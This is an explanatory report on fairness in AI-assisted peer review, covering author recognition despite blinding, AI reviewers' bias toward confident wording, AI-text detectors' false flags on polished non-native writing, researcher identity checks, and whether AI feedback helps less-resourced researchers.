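| Bauersfeld and colleagues | Text without references | 2,070 | 70% |
| Bauersfeld and colleagues | References without self-citations | 2,070 | 43% |
| Bauersfeld and colleagues | Whole paper, with 25 papers per author | 5,292 | 56% |
| Gloire and Mitra | Title and abstract | 5, in similar fields | 37–42% |
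| Gloire and Mitra | Title and abstract | 5, mostly from other fields | 69% |
| Desai and colleagues | Main text | No list | 46% |

The test by Bauersfeld and colleagues was in one respect easier than identifying authors in practice, because the right author was always on the list of candidates and everyone on it had published a lot. But it shows that removing self-citations alone does little to hide who wrote a paper. Given only the full reference list, the network picked the right author 54% of the time. Without self-citations, it still did so 43% of the time, presumably because researchers keep citing the same colleagues.

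Gloire and Mitra also tested twenty graduate researchers, who picked the right author 11% of the time, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. Something in the choice of candidates may have steered people towards the wrong names, so the comparison is not good evidence that models beat human reviewers. The models did clearly beat chance, and their much higher score when most candidates came from other fields suggests that they relied heavily on topic.

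The 46% in the last row is the share of papers for which Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named at least one author. It covers the 90 papers that an AI-text detector did not label as AI-written. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43%, and it could not have memorized the papers because they went online a month after its release.

Desai and colleagues then used 34 papers that the detector classed as human-written to check whether the model was just naming people who work on a topic. Given five keywords, Opus 5.5 named an author of 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. The conditions differed slightly, since with keywords or an abstract the model had to suggest two researchers who work on the problem. Still, the gap between 12% and 76% is too wide for topic alone to explain.

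### Who gets recognized

An AI is unlikely to recognize all authors equally often. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how well it knew each person who had reviewed for ICML in 2020, then gave it their anonymous reviews, which the conference had never made public. It identified the writers of 76% of the reviews by people it had rated most familiar, but of none of the reviews by people it had rated unfamiliar. The same pattern seems likely for papers, though these were reviews.

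Gloire and Mitra found almost no such difference. Their models narrowed five names to a shortlist of about two, which contained the right person 54% of the time for a paper's most published author and 52% for its least published. (Two names picked at random would contain the right one 40% of the time.) The list probably explains the disagreement. A model given five names only has to match one of them to a topic, whereas a model without a list, such as an AI reviewer, has to recall the name.

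If a model can still identify mainly famous authors after redaction, blinding will be least effective for the names that most influence its scores. Suppose a model adds 0.4 points to papers by eminent authors when it can identify them, and it still identifies them on 60% of those papers after redaction. Their average advantage falls from 0.4 points to 0.24. That is an improvement, but the remaining bonus goes to the best-known among them. A newcomer might also get the bonus if the model misattributes their paper to a famous group working on the same topic.

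All of this assumes that a model uses the author's name when it writes a review. Desai and colleagues, like Gloire and Mitra, measured only whether a model can name an author when asked. Neither team asked its models to review the papers, and a model might never identify the author while it is checking a proof.

### A blinded pipeline, step by step

A journal that wants to blind its AI reviewer would begin by converting each file to plain text, which drops the hidden metadata. AAAI-26 made a text version of every paper because its model misread equations and tables in the PDFs. But it also gave the model the PDF, so a university's logo in a figure would still have reached the model.

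The next step is to remove identifying details from the visible text. Alharbi removed the author block, the acknowledgements and the whole reference list from his test papers, and cropped page headers that named the conference. A less drastic method is to replace identifying details, so that "Our earlier work [12]" becomes "earlier work [12]" and the name of a hospital becomes "a regional hospital". The software should treat every paper the same way. GPT-4o mini rejected anonymous papers more often than named ones, so a journal that anonymized only some submissions might put those at a disadvantage.

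The journal then has to restrict web search. The AAAI-26 system searched for related work and had instructions to use only published papers and disregard preprints. This probably helped to protect anonymity, but the instructions didn't block preprints from the search results, so the model may still have read the preprint before disregarding it. A safer tool would search a fixed collection of published papers and return them without author names.

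Letting an AI reviewer search the web freely risks revealing who wrote a text, even when the text names nobody. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent partly redacted interviews in which 33 scientists talked about their past research. The researchers checked the results manually and found that the agent had identified nine of the scientists correctly and named the wrong person twice, though they acknowledge that this check is uncertain. Manuscripts may be easier to identify because they contain far more detail than interviews.

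After redaction, the journal can ask the model to guess the authors. It should use the same model that writes the reviews, but in a separate session so that the question does not influence the review. It should also ask for the institution, since even a guess of "probably Google" may trigger a preference. The model's stated confidence helps in judging its guesses. Across recent reviews, papers, stories and online comments, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%.

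If the model recognizes a paper, the journal could alter the title and abstract, as Howell and colleagues did, and test again. This may not work on newer models. Desai and colleagues had another model reword papers to disguise the authors' style, but the share of papers for which Opus 5.5 named an author fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. The rewording kept the papers' content, which a journal cannot change without changing the work under review.

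The last step is to find out whether recognition affects scores. Comparing recognized papers with the rest is not enough, because well-known authors may write better papers. A fairer test scores each paper before and after a disguise that stops the model from naming its authors. If $s$ is the average score, the effect of recognition is

$$(s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{disguised}})_{\text{recognized}} - (s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{disguised}})_{\text{unrecognized}}$$

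The second bracket measures how much the disguise lowers a paper's score when the paper wasn't recognized in the first place. If recognized papers drop from 6.8 to 6.4 and the others from 6.0 to 5.9, recognition added about 0.3 points. The calculation works only if the rewording itself lowers scores equally in both groups. It also leaves out papers that no disguise can hide, which may well be those by the most famous authors. AAAI-26 could not have run this test on its existing reviews because they contained no scores.

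### What redaction costs

References are the hardest thing to do without, because a reviewer needs them to judge whether a paper is new and whether it credits the right people. One stage of the AAAI-26 system compared each submission with closely related published work. Removing only the self-citations does less damage, but it can hide that a paper largely repeats its authors' previous one. Keeping them, however, can reveal who wrote the paper. Opus 5.5 named an author of 61% of the papers whose text cited the authors' own work and 30% of the others, although the first group had only 18 papers.

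A sensible compromise is to keep all the references and describe the authors' own papers in the third person, as many double-blind conferences require. The model would then have what it needs to judge the science, but it would also recognize more authors. Which effect matters more depends on how strongly the model responds to names. If it hardly responds to them, removing references would damage the review for almost no benefit.

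Removing local details can also make reviews worse, especially for regional research. A model cannot judge a malaria trial without knowing how common malaria is where the trial took place. An editor could replace the district's name with a description of its climate and infection rates, but in a country with only one malaria research group, even that might identify the authors. A study of one country's land law would be meaningless without the country's name.

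The original manuscript is needed to confirm that the ethics board exists, that the authors have declared who funded the work and that the code runs. An editor or a separate program can do these checks without passing the names to the AI reviewer, though this adds work for a journal that adopted AI to save time.

Blinding is harder for journals that use single-blind review, because their authors have no reason to write anonymously. They may mention "patients at our clinic in Basel" in the methods section and repeatedly cite "our previous trial". The journal would need software to produce a blinded version for the AI, while the editor and human reviewers kept the original. The editor would then still be able to see the authors' names when reading the AI's review.

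This arrangement still gives the editor one opinion that an author's name is less likely to have influenced, and a favourable opinion might make a quick rejection of an unknown author harder to justify. But the editor can ignore the opinion, and a human reviewer who pastes the original manuscript into a private chatbot bypasses the blinding.

Even perfect blinding would only stop the model from responding to who wrote the paper. It would leave in place any preference the model has learned for expensive experiments, popular topics or much-cited references. The model would also have no information showing that a small study came from a laboratory that could not afford a larger one.

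## Language, AI-text detectors and identity checks

A reviewer who cannot see an author's name can still judge the author's English. The paper may never reach a reviewer if software flags it as machine-written or an editor doubts that the author is a real researcher. Authors outside rich English-speaking countries could be disadvantaged in each of these ways, even if nobody judges their institution.

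The evidence on these three topics is uneven. AI reviewers respond strongly to cautious wording but barely to differences between native and non-native style. The best AI-text detectors now rarely misclassify purely human writing, but often flag papers that an author has polished with AI. Stricter identity checks are still mostly proposals.

### Plain wording and cautious wording

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tried to separate style from content. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half accepted and half rejected, in four ways. One version imitated features that linguists have found in the academic English of native writers, and another imitated those of non-native writers. The native version had a wider vocabulary and more varied phrasing, but neither contained grammatical mistakes. Of the other two, the cautious version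 had more hedges, such as "appears" and "tends to", and the confident version had more boosters, such as "invariably".

Six models then reviewed each version separately. The table shows how often one version of a paper scored higher than its counterpart; the remaining comparisons were ties. The last column shows how often only one of the two passed 4.5, which the researchers treated as the acceptance threshold.

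| Reviewer | Native / non-native scored higher | Confident / cautious scored higher | Only confident / only cautious accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
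| GLM 4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

No model scored native style higher by a statistically significant margin, but all six scored confident wording higher than cautious wording. The effect on decisions depended on how close a model's scores were to the threshold of 4.5. Claude's average was 4.6 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the cautious ones, so a modest drop changed many decisions. Gemma and Qwen rated nearly everything well above the threshold, so few of their decisions changed. Many of Gemini's reversals were probably due to chance, because its scores for the same paper typically varied by more than a point between runs.

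The rewrites differed enough for the models to show a preference for native style if they had one. Three of the models favoured the native version two to seven times as often as the other when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told them to give weight to linguistic style. But the experiment gives little evidence about drafts with missing articles and wrong tenses, because Claude wrote both versions in correct English.

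In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that AI reviewers gave lower scores to cautiously worded papers. They reworded key claims in 100 papers from ICLR 2025. On a ten-point scale, cautious wording lowered scores by an average of 0.39 points (0.52 with Gemini 2.5 and 0.26 with GPT 5.1). For comparison, adding a sentence telling the models that the paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered scores by 0.72 points.

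In that experiment, bold wording lowered Gemini's scores by 0.10 points and GPT 5.1's by 0.24, nearly as much as cautious wording did. GPT 5.1 may give lower scores to papers that depart from the field's usual tone. But in the larger experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above the originals, so the effect of bold wording seems to vary by model.

A lower score for cautious wording can be fair. "Appears to improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "improves accuracy", and a reviewer who takes the words literally could reasonably rate the paper lower. The cautious versions by Macharla Vasu and colleagues also contained far more hedging than usual, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. That is about 109 hedges in an 8,000-word paper instead of 12. An author who adds a few qualifications should see a much smaller drop in score.

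It is also unclear who this penalty affects. Native and non-native writers express certainty differently, but non-native writers do not necessarily hedge more, and the native-style rewrites contained slightly more hedges than the non-native ones. Funding may matter more than language, because a team that can afford only one dataset has better reason to write "may", but neither experiment tested this.

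### Language criticism from human reviewers

Human reviewers comment on authors' English even at double-blind conferences. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. They used software to find sentences that praised or criticized a paper's clarity, and counted how many of the paper's authors worked in countries whose applicants usually need a score on the TOEFL, an English test, to enter an American university.

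Papers with a larger share of such authors received lower ratings, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it. These gaps remained after adjustment for reviewers' comments on novelty, accuracy and other aspects of the work. They narrowed slightly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but for most groups the change could be due to chance. The exception was authors at Chinese institutions, whom reviewers then rated no more harshly than authors in general.

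Lepp and Smith describe the pattern as bias, but they did not measure how clearly the papers were written, so some reviewers may have had legitimate complaints about arguments they could not follow. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a more direct test by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, who found preliminary evidence that the same abstract gets lower ratings when written in non-native-like English. By contrast, in the *Functional Ecology* trial, papers from countries with lower English proficiency did about as well as the rest once the journal hid authors' names, even though reviewers could still see the quality of the English.

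Lepp and Smith also interviewed 13 researchers whose first language is not English, and one area chair. Several treated mistakes with plurals or tenses as a sign of the author's country, and the country as a sign of the quality of the science. One Chinese researcher admitted grading papers more harshly when they seemed to come from China. Another interviewee said that readers would blame typos on haste if a paper came from Princeton, but on poor English if it came from a university in a non-English-speaking country.

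Two interviewees felt that reviewers undervalued research on languages other than English. This fits with *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), which found more bias in reviews of such papers. The interviewees were volunteers, so their accounts show how reviewers can reason but can't be used to estimate how many reason that way.

### AI editing as a remedy

AI editing might remove much of this handicap. Professional editing can be prohibitively expensive, as Pratama (2025) notes in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, while a chatbot costs little or nothing. The people with the most to gain seem to be using it. Lepp and Smith cite evidence from computer science preprints that ChatGPT-generated sentences increased faster among first authors in China and in Europe outside Britain than among those in Britain and the United States. AI editing could also explain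 the improvement for Chinese authors at ICLR, though Lepp and Smith cannot show that it was the cause.

Some reviewers now treat ChatGPT's style as a clue to where an author comes from. Authors told Lepp and Smith that they had to remove signs of ChatGPT from their text to avoid this. A writer needs good English to notice which phrases sound artificial, so the people who depend most on the tool may find it hardest to hide their use of it. They may also be getting less help from colleagues. One researcher said that supervisors and senior students used to correct the writing in papers, but now gave high-level comments and left the grammar to the author.

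AI reviewers may be kinder to AI prose than people are. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they scored an AI-written paper above a human-written one on the same topic in 66% of comparisons, and below it in 26%. These were entire papers with different content, so an author who uses AI only to edit might get little of that advantage. (AI feedback on the science itself is a separate form of help.)

Hoch (2025) writes in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* that publishers generally let authors use generative AI to prepare a submission, with some conditions. But editors also use software to detect AI-generated text, and it may flag a paper whose author followed the rules.

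### How a detector decides

An AI-text detector gives a document a score and compares it with a threshold. One approach is to measure how predictable the words are to a language model. A common measure is perplexity:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to generate likely words, so their text has low perplexity. Text by someone writing in a foreign language with a limited vocabulary can have low perplexity too.

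In a 2023 study, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector misclassified had especially low perplexity. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary more native-like, significantly fewer were wrongly flagged. When the American essays were simplified, more were wrongly flagged.

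Turnitin, which sells a detector, responded that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Many abstracts are that short, though most papers are far longer.

Other detectors compare the probabilities that different language models give the same text, or learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on documents that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three researchers works. The table shows five of the detectors' false-positive rates, the share of human-written texts that each one flags. It covers documents from 2018 to 2022, before and after a human editor revised them.

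| Detector | Basis of the score | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Predictability of the words | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | Labelled examples | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Model probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Labelled examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Two models' probabilities | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A detector that flags nearly everything is useless to a journal editor. Part of the variation between detectors comes from the thresholds Park and colleagues chose. Still, a detector can almost entirely avoid false positives on non-native academic writing, as Binoculars did. The same human editing made Fast-DetectGPT flag more documents and MAGE fewer, so paying for language editing could raise or lower an author's risk of a false flag, depending on the detector. Park and colleagues had no documents by native writers for comparison and did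 not test commercial products.

### Commercial detectors and polished text

Commercial detectors rarely flag older human writing as AI-generated. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports very low false-positive rates for both products on essays from before ChatGPT. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results. An editor's choice of what counts as a flag can therefore matter as much as the choice of product.

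AI editing changes the results. After Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the same older abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 48.5%. Their instructions let the model rewrite freely, so a simple grammar check would probably trigger fewer flags.

When these newer detectors flag a paper polished with AI, they are correct in one sense, since AI did change the wording. The flag becomes a wrongful accusation when an editor takes it as proof that AI wrote the paper. In 2023, polishing with ChatGPT protected non-native writers from false flags, but with the newer detectors it is the main reason they risk being wrongly accused.

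Pratama compared 36 abstracts by native authors with 36 by non-native authors, all published by 2021. ChatGPT and Gemini each improved the readability of every abstract. GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but it labelled 25% of the polished abstracts by non-native authors as entirely AI-generated, compared with 11% of those by native authors.

Suppose a journal allows AI editing and receives 1,000 honest papers from each group. Its editor accuses every author whose paper gets the "entirely AI" label. If a share $u$ of the authors polish their papers, the number of wrongful accusations is

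$$1000 \times \left[u f + (1-u)g\right]$$

where $f$ is the rate at which the detector gives that label to polished papers and $g$ is the rate for unpolished ones. In Pratama's data, $g$ was zero. If everyone polished, the journal would wrongly accuse 250 non-native authors and 111 native ones. But non-native authors have more reason to polish. If 60% of them did so, compared with 30% of native authors, the numbers would be 150 and 33. The detector's error rates differ by a factor of a little over two, but the accusations differ by a factor of 4.5.

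The rates in this example are rough because they come from 18 and 8 flagged abstracts out of 72 in each group. The other two detectors that Pratama tested did not consistently disadvantage non-native authors. On the original abstracts, DetectGPT wrongly flagged 36% of non-native and 28% of native authors' work, while ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 14% and 19%.

Pratama also classified authors by the country of their institution. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticize a similar study for doing this, because many researchers at American institutions grew up or trained in countries where English is not the main language. Such misclassification would usually make a real gap between language groups look smaller.

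An author accused of using AI may find it hard to respond, because a detector gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source. Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions also look at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before they act on a flag.

### Paper mills and identity checks

Publishers also screen submissions for paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers in bulk. According to *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (Lloyd, 2026), the screening tools look for AI-generated text, plagiarism, manipulated images, suspicious citations and problematic data. Lloyd, whose company sells identity systems to publishers, argues that journals neglect the earlier question of whether the people behind a submission are who they claim to be.

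The publishers' concern is reasonable, because someone can open several free email accounts, submit a fabricated paper from one and recommend the others as expert reviewers. STM, an international association of academic publishers, asked 12 publishers how such fraud works. According to STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), fake accounts with non-institutional email addresses were the most common method, and fake reviewers suggested by authors were among the most common and serious abuses. Lloyd adds that paper mills depend on cheap automation, so even a small extra cost per identity could make them unprofitable.

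In March 2025, STM proposed a Researcher Identity Verification Framework, which lets journals choose checks to suit their level of risk. The table lists the main checks that STM and Lloyd describe, along with examples of honest authors who might fail them.

| Check | What it establishes | Who might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | An institution has given the person an inbox | Independent researchers, and staff without a work address |
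| Sign-in through an institution | The institution recognizes the person | Researchers whose institution lacks the technical system |
| ORCID trust markers | Another organization confirms a job, grant or publication | Newcomers, and people whose employer does not add markers |
| Publication history | The person has a plausible record of past work | Authors of a first paper |
| Passport or similar document | The person's legal identity | People who cannot or will not share the document |

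Some of these failures are more likely in under-resourced regions. STM acknowledges that institutional sign-in is widespread in Europe and the United States but that institutions elsewhere may lack the infrastructure for it. A thin publication record is also ambiguous. Lloyd says that fraudulent identities tend to have either no history or an implausibly long one, but a doctoral student submitting a first paper has no history either.

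STM's survey shows that fraudsters often use personal email addresses, but most people who use them can still be honest. Suppose 2% of 10,000 submissions are fraudulent, and 90% of the fraudulent ones and 30% of the honest ones come from personal addresses. A journal that flagged every personal address would flag 180 fraudulent papers and 2,940 honest ones, so about 94% of the flagged papers would be honest. A personal address might still justify an extra check, but it would not justify rejecting the paper.

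STM says that a manuscript from an established institution should carry no more weight than unaffiliated research, and it recommends offering several ways to verify identity. An author without an institutional email could use ORCID markers, show a passport to a verification service or speak to the journal's staff. Lloyd likewise calls for "equivalent routes" for early-career and unaffiliated researchers. ChronosHub's *Publisher perspective identity verification* recommends a manual fallback and continued monitoring of the results.

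These alternatives also have drawbacks. Verification services usually charge for each check, and phone calls take staff time. STM also suggests that a trusted researcher could vouch for an unknown one, which would be easiest for people who already have well-connected colleagues. It leaves open whether journals should ask for government documents at all.

The harm to honest authors is still mostly a future risk. Lloyd wrote in April 2026 that little had changed and that most submission systems still accepted a personal email address as proof of identity. If journals adopt the framework, its fairness will depend on how the alternatives work in practice, because an author who can sign in through a university in a minute has a clear advantage over one who waits three weeks for a phone call.

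## Whether cheap AI feedback narrows the gap between institutions

The best argument that AI review will help researchers with few resources is that it can give them early feedback. A researcher in a large department can ask several experienced colleagues to read a draft before submitting it, while someone working alone at a small college may not learn about the draft's problems until a rejection letter arrives months later. A language model can now point out many of those problems within minutes and at little cost.

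Recent models give good feedback. In the one large trial, mainly authors with fewer advantages revised their papers more after receiving it. But nobody has yet shown that the feedback gets more of their papers accepted.

### What the alternative is

Most studies of AI feedback compare it with human peer review, but an author with nobody to ask would otherwise get no feedback at all. An AI review could be clearly worse than a good colleague's and still help that author a lot, as long as it is right more often than it is misleading.

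Feedback before submission also avoids some of the risks of AI review. Authors can leave their names off the draft, so prestige can't influence the model's feedback. They can also ignore bad advice, because the editor never sees it. *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) adds that an AI reviewer does not get tired or compete with the author.

Authors seem to prefer this use. Lemberger and colleagues gave biologists an AI review of a manuscript that human reviewers had already assessed. The biologists rated the human reviews higher on most features, including insight, and rated the two kinds about equal on clarity and politeness. Yet when 98 of them voted on how to use AI in review, their top choice was checking their own work before submission. A fast journal that relied on AI reviews got very little support. The participants knew which review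 was which, and compared one AI review with the combined comments of about three people. Two of the three researchers behind the survey founded the company that makes the tool.

### AI reviews against paid experts

Harvard runs a service, rapidPeer, that gives university faculty advice most researchers cannot get. It pays outside experts to read an entire draft and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments before the author submits the draft to a journal. King and Worthington used the service's records to test whether a language model could do the job as well. King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer. The service has since expanded to several other institutions.

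The study covered all 124 eligible manuscripts from 2019 to 2026 and the 134 human reviews written for them. These reviews were unusually good, since specialists in each field had chosen the reviewers, and 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review's quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each manuscript twice at its highest reasoning setting. For the first review, it had only the manuscript and rapidPeer's instructions for human reviewers. For the second, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review.

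GPT-5.5, made by a different company, compared each human review with the AI review of the same manuscript. It judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI reviews written with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons and the other two had no winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written any of the reviews, judged ten pairs each. They chose the AI review in 26 of the 30 pairs.

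The AI reviews also contained fewer mistakes. King and Worthington counted a claim in a review as wrong if the manuscript contradicted it. EconoTimes gives the counts as 57 errors in 1,039 assessments for the AI (5.5%) and 152 in 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%). This check used the AI reviews written with the ordinary instructions and no web search.

An AI judge might prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that they also kept it when GPT-5.5 could read the whole manuscript. The editors did not read the manuscripts, so a fluent but mistaken review could have impressed them, though the low error rate makes this a less likely explanation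 for their choices.

Erz (2026) lists several objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. He reports that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe them as ranging from statistical to purely qualitative. He also objects that an AI model wrote the criteria for comparing the reviews and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics. He does not doubt that models review well, and he uses one on his own drafts.

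The experiment shows that a current model can match or beat advice that few researchers could afford to buy. It does not test the effect of prestige, because rapidPeer removes the authors' names before review. It also does not show that the advice works equally well for everyone, since the authors were faculty at Harvard and several other institutions, and most had presumably published before. A doctoral student without an active supervisor may have a more basic problem, such as a question that earlier research has already answered. King and Worthington did not measure whether the authors' revisions improved the papers.

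### Two journals with opposite results

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026 with conflicting findings. Rajakumar, Sankaran, Ashok and a fourth colleague compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. The human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points. The team concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

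Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. Two investigators put all the reviews into the same format and removed stylistic signs of AI. Two editors who did not know the source then scored each review on seven criteria. Reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini scored higher on five of them: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and clarity of the recommendation. (By the researchers' own significance threshold, the AI reviews also did better on a sixth, understanding of the manuscript.)

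The AI reviews agreed with the journal's final decision on 67.5% of the manuscripts, and the majority of human reviewers did so on 71.9%. That difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favors the human reviewers, because the editor presumably read their reports before deciding.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they disagree. A review can make fewer points and still be better focused. ChatGPT has also changed so much that a result for one version is weak evidence about the next. The AI reviews in the cardiology study took two to six minutes, while the median human review took 17 days to arrive. For an author without colleagues, that difference in speed may matter as much as either study's result.

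### A trial with 31,000 preprints

In an early study, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to generate reviews for thousands of papers and found some overlap with human reviews. In a separate group of 308 researchers, 57.4% rated the AI feedback helpful or very helpful, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). These ratings don't show whether the feedback changed their papers.

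*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which measured how often authors revised their papers. It took 31,020 preprints posted in the first half of 2024 and randomly chose half to receive AI feedback. Authors in this group got an email with a private link to comments on their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors got no email. Within a month, the first group had posted 0.044 revised versions per paper and the second 0.039. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but an absolute increase of one revision for every 200 papers.

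The researchers then divided the papers in four ways. Each time, the increase was statistically significant only in the group with fewer advantages.

| Less advantaged group | Increase in revisions | p-value for the other group |
|---|---|---|
| No contacted author in a country where English is an official language | 19.9% | 0.98 |
| Papers with fewer references | 26.4% | 0.63 |
| Authors with a lower h-index (a measure of how often others cite their papers) | 20.2% | 0.31 |
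| Authors at an earlier career stage | 18.9% | 0.28 |

The pattern fits the idea that feedback helps most where it is scarce. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because finding a significant effect in one group but not the other does not prove that the effects differ. The estimates for senior and highly cited authors are compatible with a small increase. All four comparisons also use the same papers, so they are not independent confirmations.

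The language comparison does not separate rich countries from poor ones. English is an official language in Nigeria, so by this definition a paper from the University of Lagos belongs to the advantaged group, while one from TU Munich does not. Because Wang and colleagues do not compare authors by national income or university ranking, their result cannot show that AI feedback helped little-known institutions in particular.

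A revision also may not improve a paper. Some authors may have returned to their paper simply because an email reminded them of it. The researchers found little difference in surface edits and a slight, inconclusive increase in changes to the content, which suggests that at least some authors used the comments. But the average includes everyone who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger. The models of early 2024 were also much weaker than the one King and Worthington tested.

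### Who can use the tools

Every author who received feedback in the preprint trial got the same feedback, without having to pay for it or know how to ask for it. Wang and colleagues designed the trial this way because people who choose to use AI differ in access and skill. Outside an experiment, these differences could cancel much of the benefit.

Price is the obvious barrier. If a subscription costs $20 a month everywhere, it takes 0.4% of a monthly salary of $5,000 and 5% of a salary of $400. A free account may offer a weaker model or less computing time, and King and Worthington's results came from a leading model at its highest setting. They also used an enterprise account and took steps to keep the manuscripts out of the companies' training data. A university can buy that protection for all its staff, while a researcher with a free account may have to choose between keeping an unpublished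 result private and getting comments on it.

Companies also do not offer their models in every country, though this may not stop many scientists from using them. Wang and colleagues cite work by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, who found that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries where it is prohibited. A ban may still make it harder to pay for the better version.

A researcher can avoid both subscriptions and bans by running an open-weight model locally, but hardware limits which models they can run. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it still needs 35 gigabytes, more than most laptops have. A model with 8 billion parameters would fit in about 4 gigabytes when compressed the same way, but it is likely to miss more errors. Even the two much larger open-weight models in Alharbi's experiment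 missed most of the planted errors. Newer open models are probably better, though the best of them are also large.

Several companies now sell reviews or tools for checking a manuscript before submission. Lemberger and colleagues list Nature Research Assistant and the start-ups qed and Reviewer3, among others. These products may offer little that a general chatbot lacks. In *A Claude skill for pre-submission peer review* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who used two of these services suspects that they mostly add detailed instructions to a leading model. The researcher therefore wrote a similar set and published it for anyone to modify. The instructions are free, but they require access to Claude and rely on a separate literature search tool.

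Writing good instructions may be the smallest obstacle. Claude made about a third as many errors as the experts when it had only the guidelines written for human reviewers, and many journals publish their reviewer guidelines. Turner suggests giving a leading model those guidelines and the manuscript, then drafting a reply to its comments as if a person had written them.

Knowing which comments to ignore is harder. The makers of CMU Paper Reviewer compared it with two other public tools on 78 papers. The table gives the average number of comments per paper and the share that counted as valid. The last column estimates the number of invalid comments per paper by multiplying the average number of comments by the share that were not valid.

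| Tool | Comments per paper | Valid | Invalid comments per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 7.9 |

OpenAIReview also produced the most valid comments, about eleven per paper. An experienced author could pick those out and discard the other eight in an hour. A newcomer might spend weeks on those eight, or weaken a correct argument to satisfy a mistaken objection. Researchers with the fewest colleagues to consult are most exposed to this risk.

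Praise can mislead a newcomer too. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of them accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, though the rate for these 137 papers may have differed. In the cardiology study, the AI reviewers never recommended anything better than a major revision. An author who asks only whether a paper is ready may get an answer that depends more on the choice of model than on the paper.

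### Free feedback from conferences and preprint servers

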